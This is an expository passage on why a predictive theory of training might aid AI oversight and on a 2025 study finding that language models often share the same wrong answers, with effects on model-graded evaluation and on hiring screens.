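Simon and colleagues argue that a predictive theory of training would help make AI safer. They think a technology is hard to regulate when no one can describe it clearly, and that a theory identifying the important variables could support oversight and control. They also expect it to give firmer foundations to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. Their argument is about theories of training in general, and the shared path could contribute to it. However, a regulator would usually care most about behaviour in unusual situations, where the path is least informative.

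The same regularity could also make different models fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
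|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. Their regression implies that, on Helm, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time.

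The comparison with random answers probably overstates how much the models have in common. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even models that had learned independently would tend to choose them. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because accurate models would agree on the true answer and the measure would count it as a shared mistake. A few models may also be near copies. One pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

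Kim and colleagues studied finished models, so their results do not show that a shared training path caused the mistakes. They suggest that similar internal representations may be part of the explanation. Overlapping training data is another plausible cause, especially given the loss-to-loss curves.

Shared mistakes can make one model's grading of another less reliable. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and none of the other 20. If both models give the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20, the judge will mark the 12 as correct and give the weaker model a score of 72 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation for models less accurate than the judge, often most strongly for models from the judge's own company. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves because they could not recognise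 correct answers to questions they got wrong themselves.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked the applicants randomly and independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. This comparison exaggerates the effect of shared errors, since sensible screeners would tend to reject the same poorly qualified applicants. Still, it shows why using models from several companies may be less of a safeguard than one would expect from their number.
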